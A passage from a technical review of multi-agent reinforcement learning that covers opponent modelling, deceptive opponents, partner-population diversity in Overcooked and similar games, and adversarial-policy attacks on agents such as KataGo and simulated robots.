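where μ can be any opposing policy that matches the target's recorded actions. In practice, the researchers penalise departures from the record instead of forbidding them. In this maze the cautious agent took the safe prize of 1. In another, the record showed the opponent running for 64 even when its rival went for 16, and the same method took the 16.

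In a chase between three pursuers and one fleeing target, the researchers gave the pursuers ten recorded episodes of the target playing against a random policy. Cautious pursuers scored 34.6, compared with 21.3 for pursuers trained against a copy of the target and 29.7 for pursuers that used self-play and ignored the recordings. With 100 episodes against a skilled policy, the copy-trained pursuers scored 27.8, still below self-play. The cautious agent won more often than the copy-trained agent in 17 of 20 football match-ups and equally often in two, though some of the differences were small.

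More varied records improved the agent trained against the copy, as one would expect if it had been losing in situations the earlier records did not cover. The agent may have been exploiting weaknesses that the copy had but the target did not. Wu and colleagues kept the target fixed and left changing opponents to future work.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this caution to learning from a fixed record with no simulator. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the record leaves the outcome uncertain while it computes a response. However, caution limits adaptation to an opponent. Milec and colleagues point out that some methods achieve strong safety guarantees by not using the opponent model when they recalculate their play, which makes them less able to exploit an opponent.

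### Opponents that mislead the model

An opponent's past play can be misleading even if the opponent isn't trying to deceive. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of a poker player who is dealt poor cards, looks overly careful as a result, and then decides to exploit that image. An opponent may also learn from its mistakes. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) studies a player that tries several strategies in practice games against an opponent that errs less often each time it meets the same position. The strategy with the best record may have won because of mistakes the opponent no longer makes.

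A deliberate deceiver can do more damage. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) analyses opponents of an agent that counts their past actions and plays the best reply to those counts. A deceiver can build up a false pattern until the agent makes the move the deceiver wants, then break the pattern for a large payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the deceiver doesn't need a false pattern, because it can work out the agent's next move from the counts and beat it every round, except when the counts are tied.

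Li and Huang's poker experiment is the clearest measurement of such an attack. The opponent baited the agent with large errors and then switched to a best response. It won heavily only when the agent had no cap on its own exploitability.

Deceiving a model can also leave the deceiver worse off. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) tested agents that took misleading routes to a goal while a pursuer tried to intercept them. The pursuer caught an honest agent 64.5% of the time and the best deceiver 54.0% of the time. It caught another deceiver, which had learned its task poorly, 79.5% of the time. A detour helped only if it drew the pursuer well away from the real goal; otherwise it wasted time.

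Caution may also help against dishonest opponents in practice. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent built for a competition in bargaining and persuasion. A conservative rule lowered the agent's score in simulated tests but protected it from dishonest opponents in the competition.

An agent can also check whether any of its models fits. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes that an agent compare the behaviour it observes with what it expected, and play defensively if the two differ too much, even if it cannot tell what the opponent is doing. This would work against the opponent that always plays paper. Under either habit in the library, the chance that an opponent would play paper ten times in a row is about one in a million, so the agent could stop using its library and play at random.

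By then the agent would have lost ten points. How much a deceiver can win depends on how quickly the agent notices and how much the agent's response can lose per round. If the agent suspects that its opponent favors rock, always playing paper could lose three times as much over the same ten rounds as the restricted response, which mixes rock and paper.

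## Experiments that vary the training population

An agent that models its opponent copes best with kinds of behaviour it has seen before, so its training population matters even when it can adapt during play. If training with only one opponent or partner makes a policy brittle, training with more of them should make it less brittle.

Researchers can widen a population by adding agents, mixing experts with beginners, or choosing agents that act differently in the same situation. They can also keep a single partner and vary the environment, such as the kitchen layout in Overcooked. These changes tend to occur together. For example, doubling the number of agents usually adds new behaviour, so researchers can't tell from a better result whether the number or the variety mattered.

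### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known method for widening a population of partners comes from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Fictitious Co-Play works as follows:

1. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed. The agents never meet, so they can settle on different conventions.
2. They keep three frozen versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners at three levels of skill without any extra training.
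3. A new agent trains with partners drawn at random from the 96. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in five Overcooked kitchens and varied the make-up of the population. The table shows the average number of soups a pair delivered per game. The test partners were a program that imitated human players and agents from new training runs.

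| Training population | With the human imitator | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 finished agents | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 finished agents with four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 32 agents at three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents at three skill levels with four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Mixing skill levels more than doubled the score with the human imitator, while increasing the number of agents had a smaller effect. With three versions of each agent, populations built from 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents led to 8.4, 9.1, 10.2 and 10.6 deliveries, and using 64 or 128 agents brought little or no further gain. Training with twelve partners of mixed skill (three versions of four agents) therefore led to a much higher score than training with 32 experts.

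A likely reason is that beginners block corridors and leave jobs unfinished, so the learner has to act in positions that two experts would rarely reach. An expert from another seed mostly shows the learner another efficient way to cook. People also create unusual positions; in the human trial, they often stood still, which agents trained only with experts would seldom have seen.

The last column of the table is the least convincing, because a third of the mixed-skill partners were untrained networks. The trial with 114 people is a better test. Each person played 20 one-minute games with agents trained with several methods. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative.

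One of those alternatives, population play, also used 32 agents, but they all learned together. Strouse and colleagues argue that agents in such a group come to play alike, so even a large population can offer little variety. Another alternative, Carroll and colleagues' method of training with a model of human play, did worse than the agent trained without human data. The human model may have been poor, since it learned from only half of the data in five recorded games per kitchen.

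### Where a larger population made no difference

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, varied population size in four games. They trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents, plus populations of 16 in Capture the Flag, where two teams try to steal each other's flag. Each population trained on a single level, and the researchers used the same set of levels for every population size, so differences between levels could not distort the comparison.

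They also measured how differently the members of a population behaved, using *expected action variation*, which is roughly the probability that two randomly chosen members would act differently in the same situation. It rose with population size in all four games.

Performance rose with population size in only two of these experiments. In Capture the Flag, the populations' ratings on the Elo scale used in chess were 751, 936, 1042, 1123 and 1145, from smallest population to largest. By the standard Elo formula, the population of two would win about 74% of its games against the population of one, while the population of 16 would win only about 53% against the population of eight. The pattern was similar in Overcooked, where most of the gain came from adding the second agent.

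In the other two games, agents from populations of eight earned no more than agents trained only with themselves. These were a game in which six players harvest apples that regrow only if others nearby are left unpicked, and one in which eight players cross a crowded grid and lose points for collisions. With five training runs per population size, a small effect could have gone undetected, but more varied behaviour did not guarantee better results with unfamiliar agents. The tests measured agents' performance in groups drawn from different populations, but did not separate a loss of compatibility from a lack of general skill.

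### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious Co-Play relies on random seeds to produce variety. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) instead rewards it. The partners train to maximise the expected total, over a game, of

R(s, a) + α × H(π̄(· | s)),

where R is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, and α sets how much variety is worth. H is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and one bit if it chooses equally between two.

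Suppose one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right. Their average policy is an even split, so H is one bit. If both partners instead toss a coin, H is also one bit, even though their policies are identical. The formula therefore rewards randomness within each partner as much as differences between partners. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies from H gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures only the differences. It is one bit for the first pair and zero for the second. An earlier method, TrajeDi, used this divergence to measure how much partners differ, according to *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025).

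Another approach, CoMeDi, rewards partners for scoring badly with one another, since partners with the same convention would score well. A partner could also earn this reward by sabotaging anyone it recognised as a stranger, so the method includes a safeguard against sabotage. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that, in a study of people playing Overcooked, CoMeDi was the only method whose agents scored better with people than an expert human partner did.

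More recent results cast doubt on behavioural diversity as a goal in itself. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse population in their Overcooked comparison, but the agent trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. None of the diversity measures they tried predicted the trained agent's performance well. Populations that helped the agent learn to infer what its partner was doing were more useful.

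Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence within four partner populations of eight agents each. Averaged over five kitchens, it was 0.429 for CoMeDi, 0.336 for the maximum-entropy method, 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.299 for their own method. The agents trained with their method played best with people, but they had also trained in many kitchens, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the partners. An average can also hide near-duplicates. In one kitchen, the two most similar maximum-entropy partners had a divergence of only 0.005.

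Partners can also differ in ways that don't matter to the learner. For example, the same response may work with two cooks who take different routes to the same pot, but the learner needs opposite responses for partners who read a signal in opposite ways. *JaxAHT* (2026), a collection of training methods and tests for teamwork with unfamiliar partners, includes BRDiv, a method for finding partners that require different best responses.

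Adding random seeds cannot produce partner behaviour that the reward discourages. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. All the self-play partners learned to make onion soup, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them spoiled the soup of a person who wanted to use tomatoes. More seeds would probably have produced more partners that made onion soup. *PopGen* (2026) addresses this by turning written descriptions of different behaviours into partner agents. Agents trained with these partners did better with new partners than agents trained with older population methods in all four environments tested, but the method has not yet been tested with humans.

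The choice of training partners can matter as much as their number. *Assistax* (2025) simulates a robot that helps people with different preferences. When the robot trained with the five simulated people who cared most about speed, its performance fell significantly when it was tested with 625 new ones. The drop was much smaller when the robot trained with more people, or when the researchers drew training and test partners evenly from the same population. If both groups come from the same population, a small drop may mean only that the new partners resemble the old ones.

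### Many kitchens and a single partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained agents only with copies of themselves, but in a different environment each time. Their work challenged the idea that an agent needs to train with many partners.

The researchers first used a small game in which two agents must stand on different green squares. In a fixed layout, self-play pairs adopt a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play did better with unfamiliar partners, but failed when the squares moved. The researchers then trained agents by self-play, shuffling the squares and starting positions in every game and leaving out the original layout. With unfamiliar partners in that layout, these agents scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 for perfect play.

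Shuffling the layout probably works a little like shuffling the colours in Hanabi, because a rule tied to one place on the map stops being useful. The agent also meets a wider range of situations, so the result doesn't separate the effect of conventions from the effect of untrained situations. The agents' score with strangers in the fixed layout fell to 0.404 when the researchers added a second pair of squares that also earned the reward, which doubled the number of ways to coordinate. Fictitious Co-Play scored 0.251 and ordinary self-play 0.083.

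Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 Overcooked kitchens, and trained every method for three billion steps. Their agents never trained in the five standard kitchens, but on average they did better there with unfamiliar partners than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random. The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

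When paired with 80 people in the two hardest standard kitchens, the many-kitchen agents scored significantly more than Fictitious Co-Play but less than E3T. People still rated the many-kitchen agents as better partners than E3T, and these agents collided with people least often. They may have learned general habits, such as getting out of the way, that suit almost any partner.

The researchers also gave copies of an agent trained in many kitchens a further 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen. This extra training made the copies better with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen, even though they practised only with themselves. They did worse in new kitchens.

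### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang and colleagues found a game in which training in varied environments was not enough to prepare agents for new partners. Two agents see two goals and earn a reward only if both go to the same one. Agents trained by self-play with shuffled goals coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners, performing about half as well as agents trained with both shuffled goals and varied partners. Shuffling the goals does not determine which goal the agents should choose, so separate training runs can still produce different conventions.

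Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, applies Fictitious Co-Play in many environments. They trained eight agents by self-play across thousands of layouts and kept two for testing. The learner trained with early, middle and late versions of the other six, also across many layouts. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's moves.

In Overcooked, these agents did better with unfamiliar partners than agents from every earlier method tested, both in the standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. They also scored highest with 73 people, who each played with agents from six methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the many-kitchen method. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar partners, so the gain over many-kitchen self-play reflects both the added partners and the added task.

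How these agents adapt is relevant to whether dependence on a partner causes brittleness. In one situation, an agent holding an onion can put it in a nearby pot that needs two more onions or walk to another pot that needs only one. It prefers the nearby pot when its partner is well trained, apparently expecting the partner to bring the last onion, but is more likely to fill the other pot itself when its partner is a beginner. Its actions depend on what its partner can do, as those of a focused policy may, but it has trained with partners at several levels of skill. As in the poker experiments with hidden records, close attention to the other agent seems to help when training has included enough variety to learn from.

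Adding variety to training can also lower scores with unfamiliar partners. When Jha and colleagues combined many kitchens with E3T's partly random partner, the average score with such partners in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. In the same training time, these agents reached only about half the training reward of the many-kitchen agents, and the researchers suspect that the combination needed larger networks and longer training. The drop is weak evidence of an unavoidable trade-off because the agents had not yet learned the task.

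McKee and colleagues found a milder drawback of varied training in agents that had finished learning. On levels outside the training set, Capture the Flag agents improved steadily, from a rating of 258 after training on one level to 1369 after training on 10,000. On a level that all of them had trained on, the rating peaked at 1245 with 100 levels and fell to 1124 with 10,000, which was still higher than with one level. It is less clear whether varying partners has the same effect, because most studies of partner variety report scores with unfamiliar partners but not how much the agent lost with its original partner.

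### AlphaStar's league

Competitive training can widen the population by adding opponents that look for the learner's weaknesses. DeepMind used this approach for AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its *league* contained main agents, which had to play well against everyone, and exploiters, which only had to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Frozen copies of all these agents joined the pool of opponents, so the main agents had to fix the weaknesses the exploiters found. Exploiters also restarted periodically from an earlier network, which encouraged them to find new lines of attack.

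A main exploiter is about as focused as an agent can be. It may well lose to everyone else, but this brittleness does no harm because the exploiter is only meant to expose weaknesses in the main agents. The league gives the main agents practice against opponents that have adapted to them, which a set of agents differing only in random seed would not provide. The racing drones trained in a league, by contrast, practiced against a fixed pool of opponents and their own past versions.

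*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) searches for partners that try to cooperate but that the learner handles badly. A purely adversarial partner would sabotage the task and teach the learner little about cooperation.

### Robust against whom?

A recent experiment shows how much a policy's apparent brittleness can depend on the opponents used to test it. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Most agents first learned to copy a set of teacher programs. Each then played 1.25 million games in a league without exploiters, against frozen copies of itself and a set of fixed players.

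The league chose opponents with a rule from AlphaStar. If the learner wins a share x of its games against an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of x(1 − x), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when the learner wins 90% of the time. Since a new copy of the learner joined the pool every 10,000 games, copies gradually displaced the fixed players as opponents. The A-plus training recipe prevented this by drawing at least 40% of opponents from the fixed players. Recipe A was identical except that it had no such minimum.

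The table covers the best 20 agents from all the recipes. The language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, received the same information as the agents. Playoff rank is the average position among the 20 agents when they are ranked by number of opponents beaten. GRPO, like PPO, is a reinforcement-learning method.

| Recipe | Wins against language models | Wins against random player | Wins against rule-based player | Average playoff rank |
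|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus: varied teachers, minimum of fixed players | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A: varied teachers, no minimum | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Six GRPO teachers | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Six PPO teachers | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| No teachers | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

A-plus came first against every outside opponent but next to last among the trained agents. Ananda Kumar's explanation is that agents that mostly play copies of themselves learn to beat strong players that play similarly, while practice against fixed players prepares agents for unusual play.

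Only the comparison between A and A-plus isolates the effect of that practice. Recipe A averaged 14th in the playoff, so much of A-plus's low position probably comes from features the two recipes share. A-plus, which adds the minimum, ranked 3.7 places lower than A by opponents beaten, and nearly 8 places lower (18.7 versus 10.8) by games won. Each recipe used one random seed, and the A-plus entries in the playoff were three saved versions from a single run, so luck in training could account for part of the difference.

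The outside opponents were also less varied than they look. A-plus had already trained against the random and rule-based players as fixed opponents, and Singh's repaired runs of Territory Paint Wars had likewise trained against the random player. The language models were new but weak, and Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against the random player. A-plus may therefore have learned to punish poor play without getting better at handling unfamiliar play in general.

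The playoff supports this reading, because most of A-plus's opponents there were also unfamiliar agents from other training runs, and it lost to most of them. Robustness to weak unfamiliar opponents is evidently separate from robustness to strong ones. Across the 20 agents, playoff rank was almost unrelated to success against the language models (a rank correlation of −0.12).

The playoff champion, however, trained with six GRPO teachers and did well against both groups. It beat all 19 opponents and won 92.2% of its games against the language models, too close to A-plus's rate to tell which agent was better against them. This result counts against a strict trade-off between doing well against one group and doing well against the other, although the champion won fewer games than A-plus against the random and rule-based players.

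### What a dose-response experiment would need

A dose-response experiment would increase the number of training partners in steps, from one to many, and measure brittleness at each step. Several studies come close. Strouse and colleagues varied the number of agents from 4 to 128 but had no single-partner group. McKee and colleagues started from one but did not measure the loss from replacing a familiar agent. *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) used a cleaner design for teams of simulated bodies that carry objects together. Each training set contained all the bodies in the smaller sets, and the training schedule stayed the same. Success with unseen bodies rose from 78.0% after training on 20 bodies to 86.3% with 80 and 89.8% with 320, then levelled off at 89.5% with 640. But the study varied the bodies' shape and mechanics, and testing the effect of fitting a policy to one partner would require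 varying how partners behave.

Researchers could use the same nesting for partners, keeping the original target in every population and tracking the score with that target as others joined. The partners' average skill would need to stay similar as the population grew. Otherwise, a larger population might help only because it included a partner that was better to learn from, or beginners that created useful situations. A separate set of runs could fix the number of partners and vary how much their best responses differ.

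Training time is harder to control. If the total is fixed, agents practise less with each partner as the population grows, and *One Policy, Many Bodies* suggests that this caused the levelling-off. If the time per partner is fixed, agents in larger populations train longer, as LeRoy and Kolb's rotating team did. An experiment that varies population size cannot hold both constant, so it should run both versions.

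The test partners should come from a source that played no part in training, such as people or agents from a different learning method. In competitive games, researchers should also test the finished policy against an attacker trained against it. For each test partner, they should estimate the best score any policy could get, so that a weak partner does not make the agent look brittle.

The results would help separate the three explanations. If adding partners reduced the loss with strangers and left the score with the original target unchanged, that would suggest the loss came from untrained situations. A lower score with that target despite ample practice would suggest a trade-off. To test for conventions, the experiment should include agents with and without memory. Jha and colleagues found that memory can be essential even with a single partner, since their agents without it never achieved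 a positive reward in the shuffled game with green squares.

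## Strong agents attacked by adversaries or released to the public

Few of the experiments so far tested a finished policy against an attacker trained to beat it. Several groups have run this test on agents that learned by self-play and went on to beat a wide range of opponents. These agents were never fitted to one outside opponent, so if they fail badly, policies can be brittle without that kind of fitting.

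### A blocker that wins lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked the simulated robots from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Those robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze one robot, the *victim*, and trained a new opponent, the *adversary*, against it. The adversary was rewarded only for winning and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long as the victim.

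In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and another humanoid tries to block it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The adversary won 86%. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary's training had found particular movements that disrupted this runner. The runner had probably never encountered such behaviour, but unfamiliarity alone does not explain its losses, because blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games.

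The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They left both policies unchanged.

| Opponent | Opponent's wins when the runner sees it | Opponent's wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

This directly tests how much the runner depends on the other agent, because only its information about that agent changes. Watching the blocker helped the runner when the blocker was an ordinary opponent but ruined its play when the blocker was the adversary. The same policy therefore shows both effects of hiding the other agent, which helped in the pricing experiments and hurt in poker.

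A runner that reacted to standing blockers and ignored fallen ones could have done well against both, so this weakness was not a necessary result of its skill against ordinary blockers. However, the adversary had trained only against the runner that could see, and one trained against the blind runner might have stood in its way.

Other victims were harder to beat. In humanoid sumo, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged victims were even harder to beat. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary is less able to confuse its victim when fewer numbers describe the adversary's body (15 for the four-legged robots and 24 for the humanoids), although four-legged robots are also harder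 to topple.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this idea without changing the body. In their game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. The attack failed at first. The researchers then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game or the rewards. The attack succeeded with 50 or more possible messages but failed with 10. An ideal player would ignore the messages, but the trained players had evidently come to depend on them.

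Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it further, which provides a small test of whether training against a single opponent makes a policy more brittle. They trained one copy only against the adversary and another against a mixture of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both copies. But the copy trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The copy trained on the mixture lost 57% of its games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48% before the repair. New adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the original adversary had, this time by tripping them.

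### Attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so better play might have removed their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learns by self-play. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's judgement with a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

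The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. This adversary led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until just before the adversary captured it.

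This *cyclic* attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and about 97% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily, so it does not beat KataGo by being the better player overall.

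An arbitrary convention is an unlikely cause of the weakness, because different training runs should settle on different conventions, yet many programs share the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it had never trained against them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games with it against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. A trade-off is also unlikely. Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could handle ring-shaped groups without playing worse elsewhere.

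A lack of training on certain positions best explains why these attacks work. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attacks, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the program gets too little practice with them, and what it learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well enough.

### Repairing KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. Within months, the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, after which the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

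*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair after more training, along with two others. One trained KataGo and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest frozen adversary and the rest against itself. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well adversaries trained against each finished program did.

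| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
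| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the work, in *Beyond the Board*.)

After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. Those adversaries had all used some form of ring-shaped group, however, and new ones won with forms that KataGo had not faced in training, though the differences look slight to a human player. More training opponents therefore helped only with the versions of the attack that they covered. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, winning 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

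The repairs made attacks require more computing. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computing as the program it attacked, but almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defence itself.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, since a program that only plays an opponent with its own habits may never explore certain positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, complicates this explanation. They trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and had both play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring-shaped pattern. The conventional network lost 70% of these games,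 and one that mixed in transformer layers lost 24%.

The conventional network had the weakness even though it never played itself. Ring-shaped groups are presumably rare in strong human games too, so a lack of such positions could explain the weakness whether or not a program trained by self-play. The mixed network's better result is weaker evidence about its worst case, because nobody retrained the adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one even with far more search.

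KataGo's public training project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to them in late August. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks, but its announcements include no results against adversaries. The 2024 attack on a transformer is some reason to expect that the new networks are still vulnerable, but the transformer attacked then was a much weaker player.

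KataGo also lost a public match in July 2026. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game and won the next two, according to the South Korean newspaper report *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese report on the second game, states that Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In that game Shin tried to simplify the position and protect his lead. This is a sound way to use a head start against a stronger player, so the result is not evidence of brittleness.

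### Training against a population of adversaries

Czempin and Gleave tested whether training a policy against more varied opponents makes successful attacks on it harder to find. They trained each policy against a population of opponents that differed only in their random seeds. The opponents kept learning to beat the policy during its training. Czempin and Gleave then froze the policy and trained new adversaries against it. Each policy got the same amount of training regardless of population size, and ordinary self-play served as the single-opponent case. This is close to a dose-response experiment, with population size as the dose and exploitability as the outcome.

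In Simple Push with messages, policies trained against two or more opponents did about as well under attack as self-play policies did against their usual opponent. Larger populations, of up to 16 opponents, gave no clear further benefit. The researchers suggest this is because the game allows only a handful of broad strategies.

Laser tag needed larger populations, of 20 to 80 opponents. The researchers used a zero-sum version of the game, in which a tagged player loses a point. Adversaries trained for an average of just under 15 million steps before they started beating self-play policies, and for almost twice as long before they started beating policies trained against 80 opponents. But training against 80 opponents took 81 times as much total computation as self-play, and adversaries that kept training still won on average.

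Self-play policies varied widely in robustness, and some were hard to beat at all. Adversaries also got worse on average as they trained longer against self-play policies, so by the end of training these policies looked more robust than the population-trained ones. The researchers think adversary training may be less stable against self-play policies. Training against more opponents delayed the first successful attack, but it did not clearly reduce the damage a persistent attacker could do.

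MADRID looks for failures without training an adversary. It was tested on TiZero, a strong program trained by self-play to play simulated football. MADRID repeatedly makes small changes to the starting positions of the players and the ball, and keeps those in which TiZero does much worse than some other available policy would. It also spreads its search over the pitch to find many kinds of failure. In some of the positions it found, TiZero's players shot into their own goal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts this method with the attack on KataGo, which needs a lot of computation for training and search.

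MADRID can show that a policy plays badly in situations its training did not prepare it for, but it places the players in those situations itself. To exploit such a failure, an opponent would have to steer a real match into a similar position, and MADRID does not test whether an opponent could do this.

### Thousands of strangers

Self-play agents have also played large numbers of people they did not train with. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, then spent four days playing anyone who wanted a match. It won 99.4% of those 7,257 games, with a restricted choice of characters.

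Driving is a less directly competitive test. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, describes a policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no data from human drivers. A single network controlled all the road users, but the researchers varied their size, their handling and the weight each gave to goals such as comfort or keeping to its lane. The same policy could therefore behave like a cautious driver, an aggressive driver or a cyclist. It outperformed earlier systems on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, which include scenarios recorded from real traffic.

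In Hanabi, by contrast, agents trained by ordinary self-play failed with strangers. Driving also depends on conventions, such as which side of the road to use, but the maps and rewards settled many of them in advance. The varied road users would also have given the policy a wide range of situations to learn from. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributed to the policy's success.

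Neither result measures the worst case. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, or about one in 170. Every team could have had a small chance of winning, or a few teams could have found a strategy that always worked. In the second case, its win rate could have collapsed once the strategy spread. In the driving benchmarks, the other cars follow recordings or fixed rules, and none is designed to cause a crash. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier work in which adversarial cars caused crashes with policies trained to imitate other drivers, even when the researchers counted only crashes that the policy could have prevented.

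Players had used KataGo widely since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack in 2022. Strong players can therefore use an agent for years without finding a weakness that a trained adversary finds. Similarly, in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), agents for a digital card game were closely matched against each other but ended up 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. That test used only one attack per agent, so some of the difference may be luck.

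### Systems that outsiders cannot attack

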